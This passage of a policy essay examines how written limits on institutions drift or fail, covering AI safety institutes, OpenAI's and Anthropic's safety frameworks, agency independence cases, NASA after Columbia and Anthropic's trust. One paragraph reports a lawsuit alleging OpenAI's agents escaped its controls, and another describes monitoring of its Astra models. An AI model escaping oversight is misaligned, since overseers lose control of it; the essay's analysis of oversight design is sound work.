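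None of these measures can show whether a change is bad. A safety committee that reviewed only releases, and began reviewing internal tests after the Hugging Face attack, would score as drifting even though it would be serving its purpose better. A change is easier to justify if the people with authority to amend the text made it openly, gave a reason connected with the original purpose, and didn't gain from it. The committee should get the text amended to match, because otherwise the next chair could drop the new reviews without breaking any rule.

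### The British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Neither institute had a statute of its own, so each government could change its institute's remit without a vote in the legislature. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and work with the Home Office on crime. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

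The American change was larger. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, assess foreign AI systems, and help resist foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome.

The British institute's work changed less than its name. In July 2025 it launched an international project to fund alignment research, which is closer to the old idea of safety than to policing or national security. CAISI also still does technical testing, but in one of its most prominent early publications, in September 2025, it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. Such tests are useful, but a body that both tests American companies and defends them against foreign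 rules has potentially conflicting duties, as the Minerals Management Service had with oil.

Both governments announced the changes, and an elected government may reasonably give an agency new priorities. The original arrangement was weak because it gave anyone who relied on these institutes to study bias no legal way to object when that work stopped.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". A scholar of nonprofit accountability argued in The Conversation that the change signalled that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety.

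OpenAI may simply have updated the tax form to match wording it was already using before the filing. The shorter wording appears on the first page of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year, and a former director used almost the same words to explain why the board had dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The directors are bound by the mission in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, not by the text on the tax form.

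The deletion still matters for enforcement because, according to the article in The Conversation, the two boards are harder to hold accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. The mission-only rule in the memorandum with California partly makes up for this. But a director who wants to release a risky model can more easily argue that it "benefits all of humanity" than that it does so safely. The memorandum also does not indicate whether the Attorney General knew about the change, according to the article.

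### OpenAI's overdue framework

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models had the capabilities the framework was meant to control. The company has since loosened the text in some respects and left it out of date in others.

OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. The clause on rivals is stricter than that summary suggests, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admits the change, and stays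 more protective than the rival.

The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to other company policies, and gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous testing by simulated attackers. Management could make these changes itself. An internal advisory group reviews proposed amendments and advises on them, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board may reverse the decision.

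OpenAI also promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, which made the next review due by 15 April 2026. No new version appeared. This doesn't prove that OpenAI missed the review, because it could have reviewed the text privately and left it unchanged. But such a review would have been poor, since the company had restructured by then and the framework no longer described it correctly.

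A second commitment concerned models with critical capabilities, the framework's highest level. OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards such a model would need. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and that until it had specified the safeguards it would halt further development. The order of events in 2026 was different:

- On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra models.
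- On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework.
- On 28 August it restarted its largest training run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as critical, still under the framework of April 2025.

*Not For Private Gain* concludes that OpenAI was improvising safeguards as it needed them instead of using standards it had already written. OpenAI would reply that it did specify safeguards, but elsewhere. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new requirements for isolating its models and for monitoring Astra whenever it is used with tools. If the monitoring system raises an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored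 work.

This is a serious response, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to list the safeguards in the framework itself. But the company can change practices described in a blog post without following its amendment procedure, and an outsider can't easily tell which of those practices are rules. The annual review was supposed to prevent this problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, so OpenAI had more than two years to write the missing standard.

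OpenAI's later statements suggest that the rewriting was slow. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, which include safety cases, or structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. By 18 November, it was describing safety cases as part of its process, along with a policy of training frontier models without live internet access. Its conduct had therefore become stricter than the framework of April 2025. This is better than conduct laxer than the framework, but a company under commercial pressure could close the gap by relaxing its conduct.

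There are also claims that OpenAI has not followed its own documents and assurances. According to CBS News, California's lawsuit alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is right, the framework assigns the main duties to the advisory group, so OpenAI could reorganise the team without formally breaching the framework.

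### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its text more directly. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause the training or release of a model if its safeguards weren't adequate for the model's capabilities. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this unconditional pledge. Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful company would do little good if its rivals carried on, because less careful developers would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

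A pause could increase the danger if it only moved customers and researchers to a company with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to stop is most valuable when the company has the most to lose by stopping, which is also when competitors are closest. If the company will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, the policy adds little to what cautious managers would do without it.

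The change also shows that a company policy has little protection. Anthropic's board could approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing the Trust's consent. The company did publish and explain the new version, so critics could compare it with the old one. Keeping a pledge that it no longer intended to honour might have been worse. Still, Dario Amodei's promise at the stock market listing to take as long as necessary over safety has less written backing than it would have had in 2025.

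### Why missions give way to profit

Competition and the need for money come up in most of these AI cases. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded their missions against the wrong people.

The chapter starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. Each shareholder dislikes pollution but knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome. Suppose one shareholder would pay $1,000 to avoid being responsible for the pollution and would gain $10 from the bid. If her vote has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she values avoiding her share of the responsibility at only $1, which is less than her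 gain, so she sells. Enough others reason the same way, and the bid succeeds. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and start polluting before one is made. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise profit.

The usual defences take power away from shareholders, for example through shares with unequal votes or a board controlled by a foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these. But both were private companies when the chapter appeared, with no scattered shareholders to guard against. The chapter argues that the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a valuable stake in the company and provide something it can't do without.

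OpenAI's reversal over Sam Altman in 2023 is the chapter's main example. His dismissal had put an employee share sale at risk, and by the time employees could sell in February 2024, the company's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion. Microsoft, the other superstakeholder, had leverage through its servers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to them would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with a board can sell or sue, but the employees and Microsoft could stop the company from operating.

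One crisis is weak evidence for a general process, and the chapter presents its account of what happened as speculation. The board's poor explanation may have mattered as much to employees as the value of their shares. Employees also don't always push towards profit. Concerns among OpenAI's researchers contributed to the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was presumably bad for the value of their shares.

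Anthropic's listing is a new test of the theory. The founders' special share largely protects the company from the hostile bid that Hart and Zingales describe. It does not protect the company from pressure created by employees whose wealth depends on the share price, or by the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has promised to suppliers.

The chapter considers paying employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. A board that has already drifted could choose easy measures of safety, so the chapter favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. A harder problem is that shares of this kind usually depend on about three years of results, while some harms may take much longer to appear. The company could instead pay staff and suppliers in cash borrowed from investors who care about the mission. It could issue them bonds that it needn't repay if it meets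 its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons those goals. But few investors would lend on such terms, and they certainly wouldn't lend enough to build frontier models. The chapter concludes that people who think AI is a serious threat shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date forces someone to reconsider a text, but its effect depends on what expires. If an overseer's powers lapse after five years unless the company renews them, management can end the oversight by doing nothing. An expiry date works better on an exception. Norway's pause, for instance, would be safer if the old exclusion rules automatically returned on a fixed date. An AI developer could likewise put an expiry date on any emergency waiver of its testing rules, so that the rules resume if nobody acts.

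Scheduled reviews avoid the risk of losing the whole text, but OpenAI's framework shows how easily they can run late. Its annual review has no named reviewer, no duty to publish the result and no consequence if the date passes. A stricter clause would require the safety committee to publish a dated statement each year, even if it made no changes, and would bar the release of any more capable model while the statement was overdue. Management would then have a reason to remind the committee. Some events should also trigger an early review, such as a restructuring, a serious incident or a model that approaches the highest capability level, all of which happened to OpenAI within a year.

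### Entrenchment

Entrenchment rules make amending a text harder than making an ordinary decision. The supermajorities that protect Anthropic's trust are an example. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the Californian nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, also entrenches its most important bylaws, including its mission. Changing them requires the agreement of three-quarters of its directors and the consent of a separate body representing its main groups of participants. Those bylaws forbid ICANN to act outside its mission, and in particular to regulate what people publish online.

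Entrenchment protects against a board that wants to rewrite its own limits, but not against one that ignores them. It may encourage boards to ignore them, because people who can't amend an inconvenient rule have more reason to reinterpret it. It also preserves mistakes. If OpenAI had entrenched its 2023 framework, loosening the text in 2025 would have been harder, but so would adding the safeguards it needed in 2026. A drafter can reduce this problem by letting a company add protections through an ordinary decision and requiring outside consent only to remove them.

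Entrenching the people who guard a mission carries its own risk. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board could override the parent company, Unilever, to protect a social mission. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, reproduced by LexBlog, they argue that the board's guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They describe Ben & Jerry's as the only earlier use of such an arrangement, so the case can't show how often guardians fail. But it suggests that someone should be able to correct them, preferably someone other than the managers they oversee.

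### Outside rulings on scope

ICANN also lets outsiders challenge its interpretation of its own bylaws. A person or organisation harmed by an alleged breach can take the matter to an independent review panel, normally of three members. An early case concerned .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, which ICANN's board rejected in 2007 after governments objected. The applicant asked for a review, and in 2010 two of the three panellists found that the board had not applied its documented policy neutrally and fairly. The ruling was only advisory, but the board approved the domain the following year. In 2016 ICANN made the panels' decisions binding and gave the panels the express purpose of keeping ICANN within its mission.

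ICANN's review process has also had problems. The bylaws called for a standing panel of experienced people from which to choose the members for each case. In 2014, a panel hearing a dispute about .africa noted that ICANN still hadn't created the standing panel. The panel hearing the case did stop ICANN from going ahead with a rival applicant until the panel had reached a decision, which shows that a review can work before an irreversible step. A later dispute, about .web, lasted from 2018 to 2021. The panel in that case found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by failing to decide on a complaint, then sent the complaint back to ICANN to decide.

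An AI developer couldn't wait two and a half years to learn whether a release needed its safety committee's approval, and a dangerous test might be over in a weekend. A small standing panel could give a provisional answer within a few days while the company held off. The panel would decide only whether an action fell under words such as "safety and security", and the committee would judge whether the action was safe. The panel's published rulings would gradually define those words, which OpenAI has not defined.

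The panel would need a complainant who knows what the company is planning. At ICANN, applicants for a domain have money at stake and a formal place in the process, so they notice when a decision goes against them. The people an unsafe model might harm have neither advantage. OpenAI's memorandum could give the right to request a ruling to the safety committee's chair, the two attorneys general and the embedded evaluators, who are the outsiders most likely to see an action that management never submitted for approval.

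## Do written limits survive changes of staff and leadership?

A written limit is supposed to bind later staff and leaders who never agreed to it. They may change the text or ignore it. Seats on the oversight body may also stay empty, leaving nobody to apply the limit. Each failure needs a different remedy. A supermajority rule, for example, makes the text harder to change but doesn't fill empty seats.

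### Replacing people one at a time

Psychologists have watched rules fade in the laboratory by replacing the members of a small group one by one. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) asked people in a dark room to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was still but appeared to move. In one version, three assistants posed as participants and claimed that it moved 15 or 16 inches, whereas people judging without them said about 4. After each round a real participant replaced an assistant, so by the fourth round the group contained only real participants. Estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version, although some exaggeration lasted for several rounds after the last assistant had left.

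In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted estimate had been too implausible and too narrow to last. They repeated the experiment with groups of four male high school students and a wider range of planted estimates. The assistants estimated 9 to 15 inches in the moderate groups and 15 to 21 inches in the extreme groups. The table shows what happened after the last assistant left.

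| Round without assistants | Newcomer's estimates within the planted range, moderate | The same, extreme | Group average, moderate | Group average, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 55% | 11.2 inches | 15.9 inches |
| 2 | 82% | 23% | 10.6 inches | 13.1 inches |
| 4 | 70% | 5% | 9.9 inches | 8.2 inches |
| 8 | 25% | 0% | 7.3 inches | 6.5 inches |

By the fourth round the extreme groups were giving lower estimates than the moderate ones, although they had started much higher. A simple model helps to compare the two. Suppose each replacement closes a fixed fraction c of the gap between the group's average and the natural level:

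gap after n replacements = starting gap × (1 − c)ⁿ

Groups that never had assistants averaged 4.75 inches. If that is the natural level, the averages in the table imply that c was about 12% in the moderate groups and 23% in the extreme ones. A complete turnover takes four replacements, which would leave about 59% of the moderate exaggeration and 35% of the extreme one. Newcomers seem to have given less weight to a rule they found implausible, since the two rates would be equal if they had compromised with their elders by a fixed amount.

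MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups of each kind, so the exact rates mean little. But the pattern suggests that newcomers to a safety committee are more likely to keep a limit if they can see why it exists. The people who remember the reason may have left, so the charter should give the reason next to the limit.

A charter has an advantage over these groups because newcomers can read it themselves instead of learning it from colleagues. An experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), which MacNeil and Sherif describe, suggests that this may not be enough. Three people who couldn't communicate each had to choose a number so that the three numbers added up to a target. The experimenters gave each group either an easy or a complicated procedure and taught it to every newcomer. The groups with an easy procedure kept it through all 11 generations, but those with a complicated one had changed to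 something easier by the fourth because the official procedure was a nuisance to follow.

How the rule is presented also matters. *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (Zucker, 1977) found that a planted judgement lasted longer when it came with an office than when it seemed to be one person's opinion. Zucker (1987) described an institution as a rule-like pattern of action, embedded in formal structures that aren't tied to particular people. A charter can create this by assigning a power to "the committee chair" rather than to a named expert. But the 1977 experiment also found that more institutionalised judgements were harder to change, which would apply to bad habits too. If a committee's first members approve everything management sends them, their successors may learn that their job is to approve things.

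Rao and Argote (2006) and Ton and Huckman (2008) studied whether structure and set procedures soften the effect of turnover on the performance of work groups and employers. Performance is only part of what an oversight body needs. With a good manual, a new committee could process releases as quickly as the old one but refuse fewer dangerous models, and measuring its speed would not reveal the decline.

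All these tasks are very different from oversight. The students estimating the light's movement had nothing at stake, and nobody stood to gain if they abandoned the planted range. MacNeil and Sherif acknowledge that attitudes people care about, such as political or religious ones, can persist for generations. An overseer may care deeply about safety, which would help a limit survive, but also has to deal with managers who would profit if the limit disappeared.

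### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an American government body that checks whether surveillance programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On 21 January 2025, the White House told two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or lose their positions. President Trump had nominated both in 2018. They refused, and he removed them. The chair was already due to leave, The Record reported, which left only one member, the Republican Beth Williams.

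A board can also lose its quorum by accident, but that is unlikely if its vacancies are unrelated. If each of five seats had a 20% chance of being empty, independently of the others, the board would have fewer than three members about 6% of the time. This calculation does not apply if one official can remove several members on the same day.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, in May 2025 a district judge ordered the government to reinstate both men. The law that created the board didn't say the president needed a reason to remove a member, but the judge held that it implied this by making the board independent.

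The government appealed, and within six weeks a higher court had suspended the order. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) explains that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power of removal. Courts have occasionally inferred such a restriction for bodies that decide cases, but the privacy board only analyses and advises on the executive branch's actions. LeBlanc and Felten also argued that the board couldn't perform its legal duties without a quorum. The court was not persuaded, because the Supreme Court had allowed removals at other agencies to take effect despite similar arguments.

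The appeal then waited for a related Supreme Court case and was still pending in November 2026. By then LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer was arguing that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted an important clause from the statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The lawyer may be right about what Congress intended, but one sentence on the grounds for removal would have spared the two members an argument about what the deletion meant. Drafters of a private charter can easily include such a sentence.

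### What the remaining member could do

The board had been in a similar position before. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that when the board was down to one part-time member, it could not start new oversight projects or advise the intelligence agencies. Its staff could continue work that the full board had approved.

In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted a policy that allows staff to keep producing reports when it lacks one. Williams said this put the board in a stronger position than during earlier gaps, but admitted that it couldn't officially open new projects until two more members joined her, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*.

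The policy kept the board working, though perhaps not as intended. In April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702, a law that lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The law was about to expire, and Congress was deciding whether to renew it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the report as largely favourable to the programme. The staff even warned that FBI agents might be searching the collected data for Americans too rarely, an unusual concern for a body that had mostly looked for misuse.

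Civil liberties groups said the staff report wasn't a real report of the board, which was supposed to be independent and have several members. These groups want tighter limits on Section 702, so they had reason to dislike the conclusions, and the staff may have been right about the programme's value. The report carried the board's name, though its cover identified it as a staff report. It included no dissent and no staff response to one. A board with members from both parties would probably have published a dissent or made its staff answer one.

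A rule for continuing without a quorum should therefore distinguish between kinds of work. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, also lost its quorum in 2025 and regained it in January 2026. In its first published decision afterwards, the Board said its regional directors could keep using their delegated authority even if it lost its quorum again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). Regional directors mostly apply existing rules to individual cases. That work is safer to continue without a board than judging whether a surveillance law is effective.

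An AI developer's safety committee could follow the same principle. While it lacked a quorum, its staff could keep collecting incident reports and checking that the company met earlier conditions, but they could not approve a new model. Management would then have a good reason to help fill the vacancies, because its next release would depend on restoring the quorum.

Delaware's default quorum for a board committee depends on how many members are then serving, so it can shrink when a member leaves. If one of the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee left, the other could act as the whole committee unless the company's own documents required more. A fixed minimum of two or three members would prevent this.

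### Trump v. Slaughter

Unlike the privacy board's members, Rebecca Slaughter had clear written protection from removal. She was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection rules. The law creating the commission let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Trump removed Slaughter in 2025 without claiming any of these grounds, and a district court ruled in her favour.

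In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the subordinates who use that power for him. The court had no doubt that the commission exercises executive power, because it makes binding rules and collects civil penalties in the billions of dollars.

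For about a year, the government acted against a law that was still on the books and had the support of a 91-year-old precedent. Then the court made the law ineffective. Commissioners in 2024 could reasonably have believed that they had as much protection as a law could give them.

The ruling soon affected other bodies. Members of at least eight independent agencies had gone to court over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. One was Gwynne Wilcox of the labour board, whose members could by law be removed only after notice, a hearing and proof of neglect or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ended her case in October 2026 by declining to hear it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026). The firm expects labour policy to change faster after elections, because a new president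 no longer has to wait for members' terms to end.

Some protections survive. The Supreme Court accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and mentioned the Federal Reserve as an example, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In a separate case about a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss for cause, the court ruled that the administration should have let her argue her side first. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls this ruling narrow. The court enforced a fair procedure, which gave her time but didn't settle whether the president could eventually remove her.

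The decision also leaves the privacy board a possible argument, because the court said Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. The board advises Congress and has no power over private companies. But it also advises the president, and the D.C. Circuit has already described it as part of the executive branch.

The ruling limits what Congress could achieve by creating an independent AI regulator. An agency that could block a dangerous model, as Dario Amodei has proposed, would be using government power against private companies, so after *Slaughter* the president could almost certainly remove its leaders at will, even if the statute prohibited it. Congress could still give the agency clear duties and let courts enforce them, but it couldn't count on the agency's leaders to resist a president who wanted a model released.

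The US Constitution doesn't stop private companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic from promising in a charter that nobody may remove an overseer for an unwelcome decision. The protection would still depend on who can change the charter and who can enforce it. In 2023, most of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats within days, although the written rules had not changed.

### NASA's engineers after Columbia

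The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam from the external fuel tank hit its left wing during launch. NASA's original requirements for the shuttle said that the tank should not shed debris, but foam came off on most of the flights with footage clear enough to check. Each safe return made the next loss of foam look more acceptable. The requirement stayed in the documents through years of changing staff and managers, who learned to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

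The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority. It would control the technical requirements, and nobody could waive one without its consent. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, the two pressures most likely to make a manager accept a doubtful waiver.

NASA created such an authority under its administrator Sean O'Keefe, and the chief engineer delegated power to selected engineers across the agency. Michael Griffin replaced O'Keefe in April 2005 and soon moved the authority to the engineering managers of NASA's field centres, which had the staff and laboratories to examine problems. The change was reasonable, since an engineer with a veto but no team can't investigate much, but it also brought the authority closer to centres that wanted their projects to fly. Griffin could make the change himself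 because the authority was part of NASA's internal rules and the investigators who had recommended it no longer had power over the agency.

Under the new arrangement, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended delaying the July 2006 launch of the shuttle Discovery until engineers had reduced the danger from another part of the foam. Griffin overruled them, and they didn't press the matter, partly because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, because many flights had returned safely before Columbia.

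NASA's managers barely discussed some of the engineers' concerns during Columbia's last flight. Before the 2006 launch, the senior objectors stated their concerns openly, and the administrator took personal responsibility for going ahead. But the investigators had wanted an authority whose consent was required, and for this launch that authority's objection was only advisory. An AI developer's safety committee could end up in the same position if a new chief executive is allowed to reorganise it.

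### DeepMind Health and xAI

DeepMind Health was the medical unit of DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. Its best-known product was Streams, an app that alerted British hospital staff to patients with signs of kidney injury. In 2016 the unit invited a panel of outsiders to examine its work and publish an annual report. In its 2018 report, the panel urged the unit to entrench its separation from its parent company so that the unit's promises would last.

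A few months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. The company argued that a panel designed for a British unit no longer suited a global business. That may have been true, but Google could have kept the panel until it had a replacement. The reviewers had useful access and the freedom to criticise, but no right to continue. The hospitals could have given them that right by writing the panel into their contracts, since Google needed the hospitals' agreement to take over the service.

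xAI gave up its public benefit status without a change of leader. Elon Musk founded the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Delaware's PBC. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own public mission. Few people noticed until the press reported it in August 2025. A company can normally make this change by a stockholder vote, and no outsider had a right to advance notice, whereas California now has that right at OpenAI. In the history of mandate drift, leaders have often rewritten their own texts, so not every lost limit can be blamed on turnover.

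The table sorts these cases by what happened to the text and suggests what might have helped.

| Case | What happened to the text | What might have kept the limit working |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's requirement on debris | It stayed, but managers ignored it | An engineer outside the shuttle programme whose consent each exception needed |
| NASA's first technical authority | A new administrator changed it | A law, or a rule requiring consent from outside NASA |
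| Privacy board | It stayed, but too few members were left to apply it | A clear rule on removal, if courts upheld it |
| Federal Trade Commission | The president acted against it, and the Supreme Court then struck it down | Nothing that Congress could put in an ordinary law |
| DeepMind Health's panel | The panel ended when its unit moved | Contracts with hospitals that bound the new owner |
| xAI's public benefit status | The company gave it up under the same leader | Advance notice to a regulator, or a vote by someone Musk didn't control |

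### Changes among Anthropic's trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's first five members were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he joined the government's AI institute. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026. Cuéllar became a trustee that month and served for seven months. Based on the announced appointments, the trust has not had all five trustees since the end of 2023, and at times it has had only three.

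No one appears to have forced out the trustees who left. This distinguishes the trust from the privacy board, and from Argentina's central bank, where frequent changes of governor were a sign of political control. Matheny and Christiano had jobs in policy and government that could have conflicted with their role, so their departure may have made the trust more independent. The vacancies didn't stop the trust from working. It had three trustees when Anthropic announced the appointments of Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the company's board. Anthropic has credited Bahl and Robinson, among others, with those appointments.

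Shah is the only trustee who has been there from the start. The others can read the trust agreement, but they didn't hear what the founders promised in 2023 or why the trustees accepted particular compromises. If management tells them that a power was never meant for a certain use, only Shah can say from memory whether that is true. The trust could reduce this dependence by keeping a private record of its reasons for each decision and passing it on to new trustees.

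An empty seat also makes each remaining trustee more powerful. A majority of five trustees is three votes, but if two seats are empty, two votes are enough. The remaining trustees also decide who joins them and when. Anthropic has announced no deadline for filling a vacancy. If nobody were left, a court could normally appoint a trustee, as it can for other trusts, but the case might take months while the board went on approving models.

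A deadline of, say, 90 days for filling a vacancy would help, as long as the company didn't get to make the appointment if the trustees missed it. Otherwise, the company might gain from delaying the consultation it is entitled to. A better default would be to let a former trustee serve until the others agreed on someone. The charter could also bar the founders and employees from overriding the trust while it had fewer than five members, since it would be least able to defend itself then.

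### When Anthropic's founders leave

Anthropic also has rules for when its seven founders leave. Only continuing founders vote inside Founder LLC, so as founders leave, fewer people will direct its whole block of votes. If five remained, three could direct the block. The founders' influence over the remaining board seats therefore won't shrink in proportion to their number.

Anthropic's board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms once most founders have gone and their special share has expired, according to a Reuters report on the prospectus, carried by KSL. Companies once commonly staggered board terms to resist hostile takeovers. On a board of seven, the groups would probably have two, two and three seats. An investor who won every contested seat could gain at most three at one annual meeting and would need a second meeting for a majority.

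While the trust elects four of the seven directors, public stockholders can't win a majority of the board, so staggered terms would mainly protect the other three directors from a sudden change of opinion among investors. Staggered terms would matter much more if the trust lost its power to elect those four, because the company would have at least a year to respond to a buyer who cared only about profit.

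The same rule could weaken the trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove a director with a staggered term only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the company's certificate allows removal without cause. The trust is a stockholder, and its main power is to replace directors. Without that exception for the trust's directors, a trustee who thought one of them was neglecting safety might have to wait up to three years for the director's term to end. Anthropic could avoid this by stating in the certificate that the trust may remove its own directors at any time, including after the founders have left.
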